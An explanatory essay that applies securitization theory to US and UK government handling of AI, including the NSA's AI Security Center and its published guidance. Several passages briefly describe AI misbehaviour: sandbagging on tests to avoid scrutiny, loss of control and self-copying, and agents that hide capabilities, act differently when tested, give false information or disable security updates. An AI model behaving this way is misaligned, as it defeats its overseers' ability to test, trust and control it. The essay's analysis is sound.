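# How government agencies turn AI into a security issue through routine work

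## What does it mean to turn AI into a security issue?

Securitization is the process by which people and institutions come to treat an issue as a security threat, through words, practices or both. The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver coined the term at the end of the Cold War. Scholars have since applied it to migration, epidemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Securitizing AI, as distinct from making AI systems secure, means moving decisions about AI out of ordinary technology policy, where officials argue over benefits and drawbacks more or less in public, and towards defence and intelligence, where secrecy is normal and the state claims wider powers.

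Between 2023 and 2026, the American and British governments gave security bodies a growing share of their work on AI. Whether that counts as securitization depends partly on which theory one uses. The usual starting point is the Copenhagen School's account, which Wæver and Barry Buzan developed.

### The Copenhagen account

In the 1980s, many scholars wanted to widen the idea of security beyond armies and borders to include pollution, poverty and migration. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, a 1995 chapter, Wæver objected to their approach. If every harm is a security problem, the word "security" no longer distinguishes some problems from others. Calling something a security problem also suggests that there is an attacker to defend against and that the state should lead the response, which may be a poor way to deal with a polluted river. Wæver argued that something becomes a security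 problem when elites declare it to be one.

The argument borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. A person who says "I promise" has made a promise. Wæver applies this idea to security, where "the utterance itself is the act." A state representative who says "security" claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block" the danger. The claim has force because, on this view, a security problem such as an invasion could bring down the political order, so a state that fails to deal with it may get no chance to deal with anything else.

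Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a full theory in a 1998 book, and Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* lays out the steps. A securitizing actor, usually a political leader but possibly a bureaucracy or a pressure group, presents a danger as a threat to the survival of a referent object, the thing that needs protection. The referent object is often the state, but it can be a culture or humanity. The actor calls for urgent measures outside normal political procedure. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim.

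The speech is only a "securitizing move" until its audience agrees, and a move can fail, for instance because the speaker lacks standing. Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), reserves the word securitization for a *successful* speech act, one that builds a shared understanding of the threat within a political community. Success shifts an issue from ordinary political bargaining to emergency treatment, which mostly excludes bargaining. Wæver regarded this as a loss in most cases and warned that power holders could use it to gain control of an issue. Desecuritization is the reverse, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining.

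Treating something as a security issue does not settle whether the threat is real. A government can securitize a threat that does not exist or leave a serious one to a junior ministry. Showing how officials came to treat an AI model as a threat therefore does not show that they were wrong.

Suppose a president announces on television that a hostile state is months away from having an AI system that could shut down the national power grid. The president says the country will not survive as a free nation unless the government immediately takes control of the largest AI laboratories, and that Congress must grant the powers to do so that night. The president is the securitizing actor, the nation is the referent object, Congress and the viewers are the audience, and taking over the laboratories is the exceptional measure. If Congress votes no, the president has made a securitizing move but has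 not succeeded in turning AI into a security issue.

Some real texts come close to this. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) classes the statement as "macrosecuritization", in which the referent object is all of humanity. The statement includes a threat and something to protect but no measure, and the Center had no power to carry one out. In 2024 a congressional commission on China did recommend a measure, a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

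Official language was often calmer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells sorted passages from twenty-five American texts by theme and compared two government documents in detail. In President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, about 20 per cent of the coded passages were about "regulation" and under 2 per cent were about "militarization". In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, about 3 per cent were about regulation and nearly 11 per cent were about militarization. The comparison covers only two documents, and the commission was likely to focus on national security because that was its subject. Still, the commission could only make recommendations, while the president could give orders to agencies, and his order was mainly about managing risk.

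### Safety and security

Engineers have long used "safety" to mean protection against accidents and "security" to mean protection against people who intend harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) apply this distinction to AI in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They call a system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm, even when its inputs, goals or surroundings are uncertain, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

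They illustrate the difference with a message sent down a noisy line. Noise may garble the message, so the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the recipient recomputes to see whether anything has changed. This catches accidental changes, but not an intruder who rewrites the message and computes a new checksum to match. The sender needs cryptography and a secret key to guard against that. An intruder, unlike noise, adapts to the defence, so the two problems call for different tools and often different experts.

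A self-driving car can be safe in traffic but easy to hack, and a medical system can keep its records secure but still give biased advice. A security failure can also cause a safety failure, since a hacker who takes over the car can crash it.

People use "safety" and "security" less consistently than the definitions suggest, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. The inconsistency is greatest over misuse, where someone with bad intentions gets help from a model that is otherwise working well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts misuse under safety. It describes a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and limits security to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Lin and colleagues sort by intention, so they count deliberate exploitation as a security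 problem. Officials who talk about *national* security mean protecting the state and its people from adversaries, who might misuse a model, steal it or build a better one.

If a stranger tricked a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent, Bengio and colleagues would call it a safety failure, Lin and colleagues a security failure, and an intelligence agency a threat to the nation. The chatbot is the same under each label, but the label can determine which office handles the case.

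Another difficulty with drawing the line at intention is that it works best when the adversary is a person. Lin and colleagues place misaligned goals, where a model pursues something its makers did not want, under safety because nobody is attacking. But Bengio and colleagues' glossary includes "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real ability on a test, potentially to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions. A tester who suspects sandbagging has to think like a security engineer, although no human enemy is involved. So when a government replaces "safety" with "security" in an institute's title, as Britain did in 2025, one cannot tell from the new title alone which risks, if any, the staff have stopped studying.

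### Terms and organisations

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability of its time, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or the computing power used in training. This definition is scientifically sensible, but it means someone has to decide which models count.

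An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might ask it to break into a practice computer network. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests. Evaluators often test a model with and without them to measure separately whether it can do harm and whether it will. Classified information is information that a government restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know it, because it judges that disclosure would damage national security.

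A handful of organisations do most of the work:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian cyber agency, and helps defend federal networks and services such as power and water.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, develops measurements and technical standards. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.
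- The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), inside Britain's science and technology ministry, tests frontier models and studies their risks.
- The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025, runs the American armed forces and buys AI for them.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the American intelligence agencies, the NSA among them.

The NSA's protective role centres on what American law calls national security systems. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition as government information systems that involve intelligence activities, codes, weapons or the command of military forces. A commercial chatbot on a company's own servers does not fit this definition.

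### A shift without a declaration

Yet on 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the NSA a role in judging commercial AI models through Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA sixty days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Companies could then volunteer such models for government access up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026).

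On the Copenhagen account, secret tests and an intelligence agency's early access to a company's product should follow a dramatic declaration. The signing of Trump's AI executive order was close to the opposite. Trump had planned a ceremony in May but called it off at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE in *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The eventual signing was private, according to NTD in *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026). The order's stated purpose, which Pompilio (2026) quotes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, was to promote innovation and security by "working collaboratively" with industry. Because this was an executive order, Congress, the most obvious audience, did not have to vote to accept or reject anything.

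In June, a presidential memo called for deeper partnerships between security agencies and AI companies and for the protection of frontier models from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In September, the vice president presented another order and an accord with industry as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). By mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a de facto licensing system for AI models. The administration had still not published the framework governing it.

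One event fits the Copenhagen picture better. On 4 October President Trump publicly put an intelligence chief in charge of AI when he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). But the announcement came four months after the June order, so it cannot explain that order. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Clayton shares the leadership with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates consumer protection and competition. The force's planned contacts also include consumers and religious organisations. This looks at least as much like ordinary politics as like an emergency.

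A defender of the Copenhagen account could reply that the speeches had already happened, and that the agencies were acting on a settled view after years of warnings about China and about extinction had persuaded Washington. A defender could also reply that this isn't securitization, because a voluntary review is not an exceptional measure. Both replies are reasonable, and the second has some force against treating every classified document as a sign of an emergency. But neither does much to explain how the work ended up in one office rather than another. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, identifies a similar gap. It argues that securitization theory explains why AI reached the security agenda but offers limited insight into how officials then put the idea into practice.

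In *Moving Forward Together*, Bourbeau (2014) contrasts the Copenhagen School's "logic of exception" with the Paris School's "logic of routine". The Paris School looks for security in the patterned daily work of bureaucrats and security professionals. Bourbeau also raises the possibility that speeches come after the practices, to legitimise what officials are already doing.

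## How can routine agency work do this without a speech?

The Paris School grew out of research on European police forces, border guards and intelligence services in the 1990s. Its central figure is the French political sociologist Didier Bigo. The name refers to the city but is also an acronym, which one of Bigo's 2018 articles spells out as "Political Anthropological Research for International Sociology". These scholars study security officials roughly as an anthropologist studies a village, asking what the officials do all day, whom they compete with and what they take for granted.

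Bigo's best-known case is migration. He published an article on it in French in 1998, in *Sécurité et Immigration*, a special issue of *Cultures & Conflits*, and one in English with nearly the same title in 2002.

### How migration became a security matter

By the end of the 1990s, European politicians, police and newspapers often discussed migration together with terrorism and crime. In the 2002 article, Bigo argues that security organisations' own interests and equipment contributed a lot to this, though their officials tended to say that they were responding to new threats. After the Cold War, intelligence services and parts of the military needed a new role, and police forces also wanted budgets and missions. These organisations had earned authority by fighting terrorists, spies and counterfeiters, and they used it to speak about people who crossed borders or whose parents had. They also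 had computer databanks, profiling and phone tapping, which they could use on travellers as easily as on suspects.

Bigo calls the result a "governmentality of unease". Governmentality is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for governing people by managing populations and shaping behaviour rather than just giving orders. Bourbeau quotes Bigo's claim that institutions use unease, a steady, low-level worry, or "encourage it if it does not yet exist", to confirm their role as protectors. On this view, security need not involve survival or urgency, so nobody has to announce that the nation is in imminent danger.

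Agencies can turn an issue into a security issue without anyone planning it. A border officer who adds a name to a database is just doing the job, and probably has no opinion on whether migration should count as a security issue. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran, Bigo and colleagues, 2010), a survey of the approach, draws on the political scientist Vincent Pouliot to argue that a practice can serve a goal "without being consciously informed by it".

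Bigo doubts that a better understanding of migration would stop politicians and journalists from treating migrants as a threat, although charities and academics often assume it would. Some organisations have built budgets, careers and computer systems around the threat, and better information does not change that.

### Field, capital and habitus

Bigo took three of his main concepts from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. One is the field, a social space in which organisations compete for the same prizes. Balzacq and colleagues compare it to a magnetic field, because the prizes attract everyone in it, and to a battlefield, because the organisations fight over ground. Organisations must commit resources to enter it. In the migration case, the competitors included police, customs, border guards, soldiers, intelligence services and private contractors. They competed for money, missions and the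 right to say what the danger was.

Capital is whatever gives an organisation influence in that competition, including money, legal powers, reputation, expertise and access to secrets. Suppose a charity and an intelligence service disagree about whether a group of asylum seekers is dangerous. The charity may know the people far better, but the service can say that it has seen files the charity has not, and in this field that is usually enough to win the argument.

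Habitus is the set of lasting dispositions that people pick up from their training and careers, and it makes some responses feel obvious. A police officer who receives a list of new arrivals may look for suspects without being told to, and a doctor may likewise look for people who need treatment. People also carry habits from one field to another. Balzacq and colleagues give the example of policing methods that British forces developed in Northern Ireland, used in Kosovo and then brought back to the United Kingdom.

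The boundaries of a field can move, which changes who matters in it. During the nineteenth century, most Western states gradually gave crime and public order to the police and kept the army for external enemies. From the 1970s that division weakened, as police worked abroad against terrorism and organised crime and soldiers took on tasks at home. Balzacq and colleagues attribute this more to struggles between the organisations than to a dramatic change in crime. Customs officers, police liaison officers and gendarmes (police with military status) had seemed marginal because their work fell between policing and defence, and they now became more important for the same reason.

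The field also crosses national borders. *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security* (Bigo, 2024) describes transnational "guilds" of security professionals, whose members may feel more loyalty to foreign colleagues than to their own politicians. The guilds cooperate, but they also compete over which threats should take priority.

### Small acts and loaded tools

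If security comes from work like this, there may be no particular day on which an issue became a security issue. Jef Huysmans, a scholar of international politics, developed this idea in a 2011 article on "little security nothings". The word "act" in "speech act" suggests a break with what came before. Huysmans was interested in activities too small to look like a break, such as programming software, collecting data or watching camera footage. Each is trivial, but together they can spread suspicion widely. He also objected, in a line that Bourbeau quotes, that the Copenhagen approach "implies an elitist vision of politics", since only prominent people can make the kind of speech it studies.

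The Belgian scholar Thierry Balzacq defines an instrument of securitization as a social and technical arrangement "embodying a specific threat image". In other words, a tool has an idea of what the danger is built into it, and people who use the tool adopt that idea whether or not they have thought about it. Suppose a ministry builds a database that stores asylum seekers' fingerprints and lets the police search them. A clerk who registers a family is now adding them to a pool of possible suspects, even though nobody has said that asylum seekers are probably criminals.

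Tools also shape who takes part and how. The European Union's justice and home affairs databases all collect, store and exchange information, but they differ in what they hold, how long they hold it and who may retrieve it. Officials may well have made these choices for technical reasons, but the choices still determine which agency can look for whom. Agencies also find new uses for data already collected, such as fingerprints, and Balzacq and colleagues add that such databases are under constant pressure to take on new functions.

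Ordinary law can work as a tool in the same way. France has "waiting zones" in airports, ports and railway stations for people it has not admitted. A person in one is physically in France but has not legally entered it, and so has fewer rights to appeal or to see a judge. This remains true if the person is taken to hospital. Parliament created the zones through normal legislation, without suspending the constitution or declaring an emergency. The United States has used a similar device for people in its territorial waters, and Australia for people on certain islands.

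### What happened in France

Bourbeau tested both ways of thinking on French migration policy, and neither entirely fits the results. In July 1992 the French parliament passed a law recognising an existing practice of detaining migrants. But speeches had also come before the law. In November 1991 the interior minister called uncontrolled migration a threat to France's "fundamental national interest". In 1993, after the law passed, a later interior minister, Charles Pasqua, warned that national cohesion might "explode". Both statements are close to textbook securitizing moves. Meanwhile, the number of people applying for asylum in France had fallen from 61,000 in 1989 to 29,000 in 1992.

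The clearest evidence for the role of routine comes from France after 1997. A Socialist government took office that year and Prime Minister Lionel Jospin spoke of migration in fairly positive terms, but detention continued to grow. In February 2001 the crew of a freighter, the *East Sea*, ran it aground on the Riviera with 910 Kurdish migrants on board, more than half of them children. Jospin did not declare them a threat to France, but within hours officials had turned a nearby military base into a detention centre and bused the passengers there. Language still mattered, even though it was not about an emergency, because both the government and the opposition called the passengers illegal immigrants, which undermined any claim to asylum.

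French officials counted about 3,900 detained migrants in 1992, just over 7,000 in 1998, more than 35,000 in 2000 and 56,000 in 2011. Bourbeau interprets this rise as a security practice becoming embedded in French institutions. The long-term trend fits that interpretation, but habits that form slowly can't explain the fivefold jump between 1998 and 2000, which could partly reflect a change in what officials counted.

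The jump also illustrates Bourbeau's main criticism of the Paris School, that a theory of routine is good at explaining why things continue but bad at explaining why they change. The Copenhagen School has the opposite weakness, because it focuses on the big moments and neglects what happens between them. Bourbeau suggests using both, since a speech or a crisis may set a country's direction and routine then "locks in" that direction. He also thinks Bigo pays too much attention to security professionals. Newspapers, religious groups and charities can also affect what people see as a threat, and someone can speak with authority without holding an official position.

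### Six steps from ordinary policy to security

Together, these accounts suggest how AI could become a security issue without a decisive speech. None of the scholars lists the steps below in this form, and their cases show that the order can vary. The example is a hypothetical small civilian office that tests chatbots and publishes its findings.

1. A mandate moves. The government transfers the office to a security ministry, gives part of its work to an intelligence agency, or adds national security to its legal duties. In Bourdieu's terms, a competitor in the field has won a prize. An observer would see a new order, a new budget line or a new boss. If the office gets a new name but keeps its duties, its money and its reporting line, not much has moved.

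2. People with security careers arrive. They bring their habitus with them, and with it a sense of which questions are worth asking. Signs would include job advertisements that require a security clearance, staff on loan from intelligence agencies, and directors with military backgrounds. Counting them is not enough, because a former intelligence officer may simply learn to do the office's existing work.

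3. Staff re-sort risks into threat categories. The office used to organise its reports by harm, with chapters on bad medical advice, biased hiring and help with cyberattacks. It now organises them by adversary, with chapters on hostile states, criminals and terrorists. Bad medical advice has no enemy behind it, so there is no obvious place to put it. One can check for this by comparing contents pages, test plans and staff time before and after. An office that adds cyberattacks and still tests medical advice as carefully as before has widened its work, which is different.

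4. Access rules change. The office publishes less, asks visitors for clearances and stops sharing data with universities. People on the inside gain capital, since outsiders can no longer check what they say. An observer would look for classification markings, refused requests for records and changes in who attends meetings. Access does not always tighten as a security practice grows, however. France gave the Red Cross, the United Nations refugee agency and some other organisations partial entry to its detention centres in 1995, while the number of detainees was rising.

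5. Tools and templates spread. Another agency needs a way to test chatbots and copies the office's checklist, because this is quicker than writing one. The checklist carries its picture of the threat along with it. The same definitions and phrases would then turn up in other agencies' guidance, in contracts and in allied governments' documents. A tool can even outlive its own defeat. Bigo describes how the US Senate rejected Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon programme for mass data analysis after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and how it nonetheless became a model for later surveillance programmes.

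6. The arrangement comes to seem normal. New staff have never known another one. Budgets pass without debate, and officials who have to explain why the office is secret reply that offices of this kind always are. A change of government provides a good test, as it did in France in 1997. If a new minister can reverse the arrangement with a memo, and nobody much minds, it had not become normal.

The steps can reinforce one another. Secret work is easier once most of the staff have clearances, and secrecy then excludes the people most likely to ask why the reports no longer include medical advice. But one step does not always lead to the next. An office might receive a security mandate, hire two retired colonels and otherwise continue as before.

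The dates of the changes help test whether routine work caused them. If an office changed its categories a year before new staff arrived, the new staff's habits cannot be the cause. If the changes came a few weeks after a serious cyberattack, the attack is an obvious rival explanation. If all six changes carried out instructions in a president's emergency speech, a theory of routine would be largely unnecessary.

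### Four objections

If paperwork can securitize an issue, it is hard to rule out any paperwork, because every ministry hires people, issues guidance and signs contracts. Bourbeau complains that the Paris approach offers little help in telling security practices from ordinary political ones. Balzacq and colleagues make the problem worse by refusing to define security, which they call a "kaleidoscope of practices" with no core meaning. openDemocracy's *Global preventive security and its unbearable lightness* describes police, soldiers, biologists, climatologists and computer engineers all helping to predict threats, and observes that "superficially, nothing seems to escape" securitization.

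The best reply is to choose a rule before looking at the evidence. A routine could count as securitizing only if it both treats the issue as a threat to the state or its people and changes who may decide or who may know. Buying laptops for an intelligence agency does neither. Publishing advice on protecting an AI system from foreign hackers does the first but perhaps not the second. A secret test that helps determine whether a company can release a model does both. Balzacq and colleagues might reject this rule because it gives security a fairly fixed meaning, and some cases will remain arguable. The rule still seems worth adopting, because a theory that counts everything as evidence could never be shown to be wrong.

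Another objection is that words and practices cannot be separated. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the change was both speech and practice, because it sent the public a message and also put the new name on contracts and job advertisements. Guidance, mandates and threat categories also consist almost entirely of words. Copenhagen scholars can also reply that they have always regarded speaking as a kind of doing, and Bourbeau agrees that the two schools share this view.

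Defenders of the Paris School can accept nearly all of this. Balzacq and colleagues say that practices with and without words are "equally important" for the analyst. The schools differ over the kind of words involved. A president who asks the nation to accept emergency powers needs the nation to agree, while an official who changes a heading in a template needs, at most, a manager's signature. In a case like the British one, it is useful to find out whether the duties, staff and tests changed, and whether they changed before or after the name did. But the objection is right that nobody can show that routine caused a shift merely by pointing to documents and saying that they are not speeches.

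A theory built on European borders may also not fit American and British work on AI. The American and Australian parallels to the French waiting zones help a little, but they concern migrants too. *The Concept of security in horizon 2020 research* (Strasser, 2021) applies the concepts to the European Union's research programme, and a 2020 article by Bigo is about a "guild" of digital specialists behind Europe's linked databases. Both subjects are closer to AI but still European.

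Some of the theory should apply easily to American agencies, which also compete for budgets and whose officials also have habits. But the balance of power is very different. A border guard deals with people who have little money, few rights and no secrets that the guard needs. An agency that wants to test a frontier model deals with a rich company that built the model and usually knows more about it. The company can lobby, refuse to cooperate or hire the agency's best staff. Bigo's 2024 article partly allows for this, since he says internet companies can be more powerful than state representatives. Anyone who applies the theory to AI therefore has to treat the companies as competitors in the field as well as targets of control.

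Critics can also say that the theory assumes security treatment is bad, and there is strong evidence that it does. Balzacq and colleagues put brackets in "(in)securitization" because they think that protecting one group creates fear and danger for others. They even claim that attempts at maximum security *always* produce maximum insecurity, which is much too strong. If a company puts a better lock on the computers that store its most dangerous model, thieves are worse off, but it is hard to see how anyone else becomes less safe.

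The mechanism does not depend on the threat being exaggerated. An agency can gain money and influence from a real threat, as fire departments do from fires. In the French case, asylum applications had fallen, which was separate evidence that ministers' alarm did not match the trend. Critics and supporters of AI policy need separate evidence too. Academics who write about migration as a security issue, even critically, may also strengthen the idea that it is one, a problem Huysmans (1998) discusses in *Dire et écrire la sécurité*. He quotes defenders of the term "societal security" who admit that their concept carries a similar risk and conclude that they have to take it.

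### What Bigo says about AI

In the 2024 article, Bigo discusses AI mostly as a tool for security professionals. Software can find correlations in huge collections of data, and officials can then act against people who haven't done anything yet because they resemble people who have. Bigo compares this to the "future perfect" tense, because officials speak as if they already know what a person *will have done*. This weakens the presumption of innocence, since people can change their minds up to the last moment and a prediction from past data leaves little room for that. He writes that some talk about AI comes close to reviving the religious idea of predestination. He also describes remote digital surveillance as a "blessing" for signals intelligence services, special police and border guards.

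He blames politics rather than technology for the link between suspicion and prediction. He calls the link "a political move" and traces it to conservative security policies in the late 1990s and then to the American "war on terror". On this account, a government with different politics might have used the same software differently.

Bigo is also sceptical of AI as a possible catastrophe in its own right. He regards warnings about nuclear weapons and the environment as serious and well founded, but puts the idea of AI replacing humanity in a weaker group, alongside talk of a global civil war full of cyber threats. He offers no technical argument for this ranking, so it is weak evidence about how dangerous AI is. His objection to such scenarios is more useful. He thinks they draw attention away from structural problems and towards people with bad intentions, until "the search for structural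 risks is transformed into the search for intentional threats". The structural problems he has in mind with AI include companies' secrecy about their algorithms and a drive for profit that increases inequality. This is close to the third step above, in which risks without an enemy are displaced.

Applying Bigo's theory to agencies that test AI models as possible dangers extends it, because he does not examine such agencies. He concedes that an approach based on Foucault tends to be too general, and recommends looking closely at particular professions. He points out that services that share a database still search it for different people. One looks for criminals, another for people involved in political violence, and a third for irregular travellers. Agencies could likewise test the same AI model for different dangers. A cyber agency would probably test whether it can break into networks,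 and a health regulator whether it gives patients bad advice.

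## What does the NSA's AI Security Center do, and what does its guidance count as risk?

The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center (AISC) mostly does the kind of work that the Paris School studies. Its staff write advice, meet companies and look for weaknesses in AI systems. General Paul Nakasone, the agency's outgoing director, announced the centre on 28 September 2023 and warned that America's lead in AI "should not be taken for granted", according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). He was speaking publicly at the National Press Club in Washington, but he described an office reorganisation and did not ask for emergency powers. The centre would bring together the NSA's existing AI security work and become the "focal point" for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to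 open at National Security Agency*.

The AI Security Center (AISC) mainly serves the companies that supply the military (the defence industrial base) and the owners of national security systems. The NSA (2024) listed the centre's tasks as finding and countering weaknesses in AI, building partnerships, promoting good security practice and staying ahead of adversaries' methods. The agency put the AISC inside its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, an unclassified hub where officials and companies exchange information about hacking threats. By mid-2026 the hub was working with 1,900 private organisations, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for key cybersecurity posts*.

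Tahira Mammen became the AISC's acting chief in December 2023. She had joined the NSA in 2005 through a programme for mathematicians who work on codes, and had spent more than a decade in computer network operations, according to *Tahira Mammen*, a profile from the intelligence industry association INSA. Bourdieu's idea of habitus is about this sort of career, and the NSA advertises it by promising to bring "a hacker mindset to defense" on the centre's web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

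The same page doesn't give a staff number, a budget or the name of a current chief. It has a new title because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The new name changed little, since the tasks on the page are nearly the same as in 2024.

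In September 2026 the NSA started replacing its directorates with five "mission centers", including one for AI with its own chief, according to anonymous sources in Matishak (2026), *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*. It was unclear what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, and therefore to the AISC. The NSA had also lost thousands of career staff in roughly the previous year, but outsiders cannot tell how many of them worked on AI.

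### The first guidelines

The AISC is best known for its published guidance. The series began in November 2023 with *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre led rather than the AISC. The NSA and CISA co-wrote it, and agencies from 18 countries, including every G7 member, endorsed it, according to ITPro's *NCSC announces global guidelines on AI security*.

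The guidelines are for anyone who builds a system that uses AI, and they cover every stage from design to operation. At the design stage, developers should identify the system's risks and ask whether the job needs AI. While building the system, they should check their suppliers' software and keep records of data, models and prompts. They should restrict access to the model when they release it, and log what users type in once it is running so that they can investigate a break-in. The NSA added that these steps do not replace ordinary cybersecurity.

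### Inside *Deploying AI Systems Securely*

The AISC led work on its first guidance document, the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published on 15 April 2024. CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain also signed it. The guidance is for organisations that run an AI system somebody else built, such as a defence contractor that installs a commercial model on its own servers. It does not cover an office whose staff use a chatbot on the maker's website.

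The document's first goal is to improve the "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" of AI systems, the three standard aims of computer security. Suppose the contractor's model predicts when aircraft parts will fail. Confidentiality means that outsiders cannot copy the model or read the maintenance records. Integrity means that nobody can tamper with the model, for instance to make it miss a cracked turbine blade. Availability means that the model works when the mechanics need it. In all three cases, the risk is that someone will steal, alter or shut down a valuable asset.

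The agencies call AI systems "highly valuable targets for malicious cyber actors" and recommend a mindset that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". This advice may reflect what Bigo calls "unease", although network engineers also give it for ordinary systems such as payroll.

The strictest advice concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. The agencies call them "the essence of the AI system". Someone who copies the weights benefits from the computing power, data and research behind them without paying for any of it. The agencies therefore advise organisations to keep the weights in a separate, highly restricted part of the network or in special hardware, and to require two people to act together before anyone can reach them. In September 2024, General Timothy Haugh, Nakasone's successor, likewise put protecting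 intellectual property alongside defending models when he described the centre's value, according to a news item on the site of the Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing.

A less noticeable recommendation is that the person responsible for an organisation's cybersecurity should also be responsible for the cybersecurity of its AI systems. If another department wants to run an AI system, it should work with the IT department to confirm that the system will meet the organisation's standards. This is sensible, since attackers may target a system whichever department bought it. It also gives security staff a say over projects that a research or personnel department might otherwise have run alone.

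The rule suggested earlier requires both a threat to the state or its people and a change in who may decide or know. By that rule, the April document is a weak case of turning AI into a security issue. The agencies write about hostile actors, but they marked the text for unrestricted sharing, and their advice changes decisions only inside the organisations that follow it.

### What the three aims leave out

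The contractor's model can meet all three aims and still be dangerous. If its training data included few old aircraft, its predictions about them may be badly wrong even though nobody has attacked the model. In computer security, integrity is about unauthorised changes, so these errors don't count as a lack of integrity, even though they might in everyday English.

Biased results fall outside the three aims for the same reason, as do false answers from a model nobody has tampered with. The aims also leave out the people a system makes decisions about, since a bank's model can wrongly refuse someone a loan while the bank's property stays safe.

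The guidance's largest omission is a model that acts against its operators' wishes without any attacker. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. In this case, people need protection from the AI system itself. The agencies recommended protecting model weights with human thieves in mind, though this might also help a little by making it harder for the system to copy itself elsewhere.

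The agencies give some attention to risks other than attacks. They mention managing risks "to and from" an AI system, and they ask for accuracy tests whenever an organisation updates a model. They also cite the standards agency NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which covers many more risks, including bias. But they sometimes treat an ordinary fault as a possible sign of an attack. For example, they tell operators to watch for data drift, a gradual change in the data that a model receives, because it could be a sign that someone has compromised the model. Drift can also make a model less accurate without anyone attacking it.

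### How later guidance widened the frame

The AISC's *AI Data Security* of 22 May 2025 made drift a danger in its own right, alongside weaknesses in the data supply chain and maliciously modified data (NSA, 2025). The agencies that signed in 2024 signed again, except Canada's. They advised organisations to record where data came from, use digital signatures to show that changes were authorised, and rely on trusted computing infrastructure. The NSA aimed the guidance mainly at the Defense Department, national security systems and defence contractors. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), described the main readers more broadly, as civilian and defence agencies and private operators of critical infrastructure.

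On 3 December 2025 the NSA joined CISA, the Australian agency and others in releasing *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, as the NSA announced. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. The principles include advice on setting up oversight of AI in these systems.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, departs most clearly from the 2024 approach. It covers AI agents, which can take actions, such as sending email or approving a payment, as well as answer questions. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, wrote it with the NSA, CISA and the Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies, for government, critical infrastructure and industry. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive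 tasks and never to give them unrestricted access.

The agencies sort the risks into five groups. The first three are excessive permissions, poor design and interconnected parts failing together. The fourth is accountability, since it can be hard to work out which of several agents caused a mistake. The fifth is behaviour, and many of these risks involve no attacker. For example, an agent that has to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require a restart. The agencies also warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their true capabilities, and that agents may behave differently during a test. The April 2024 document did not include risks like these.

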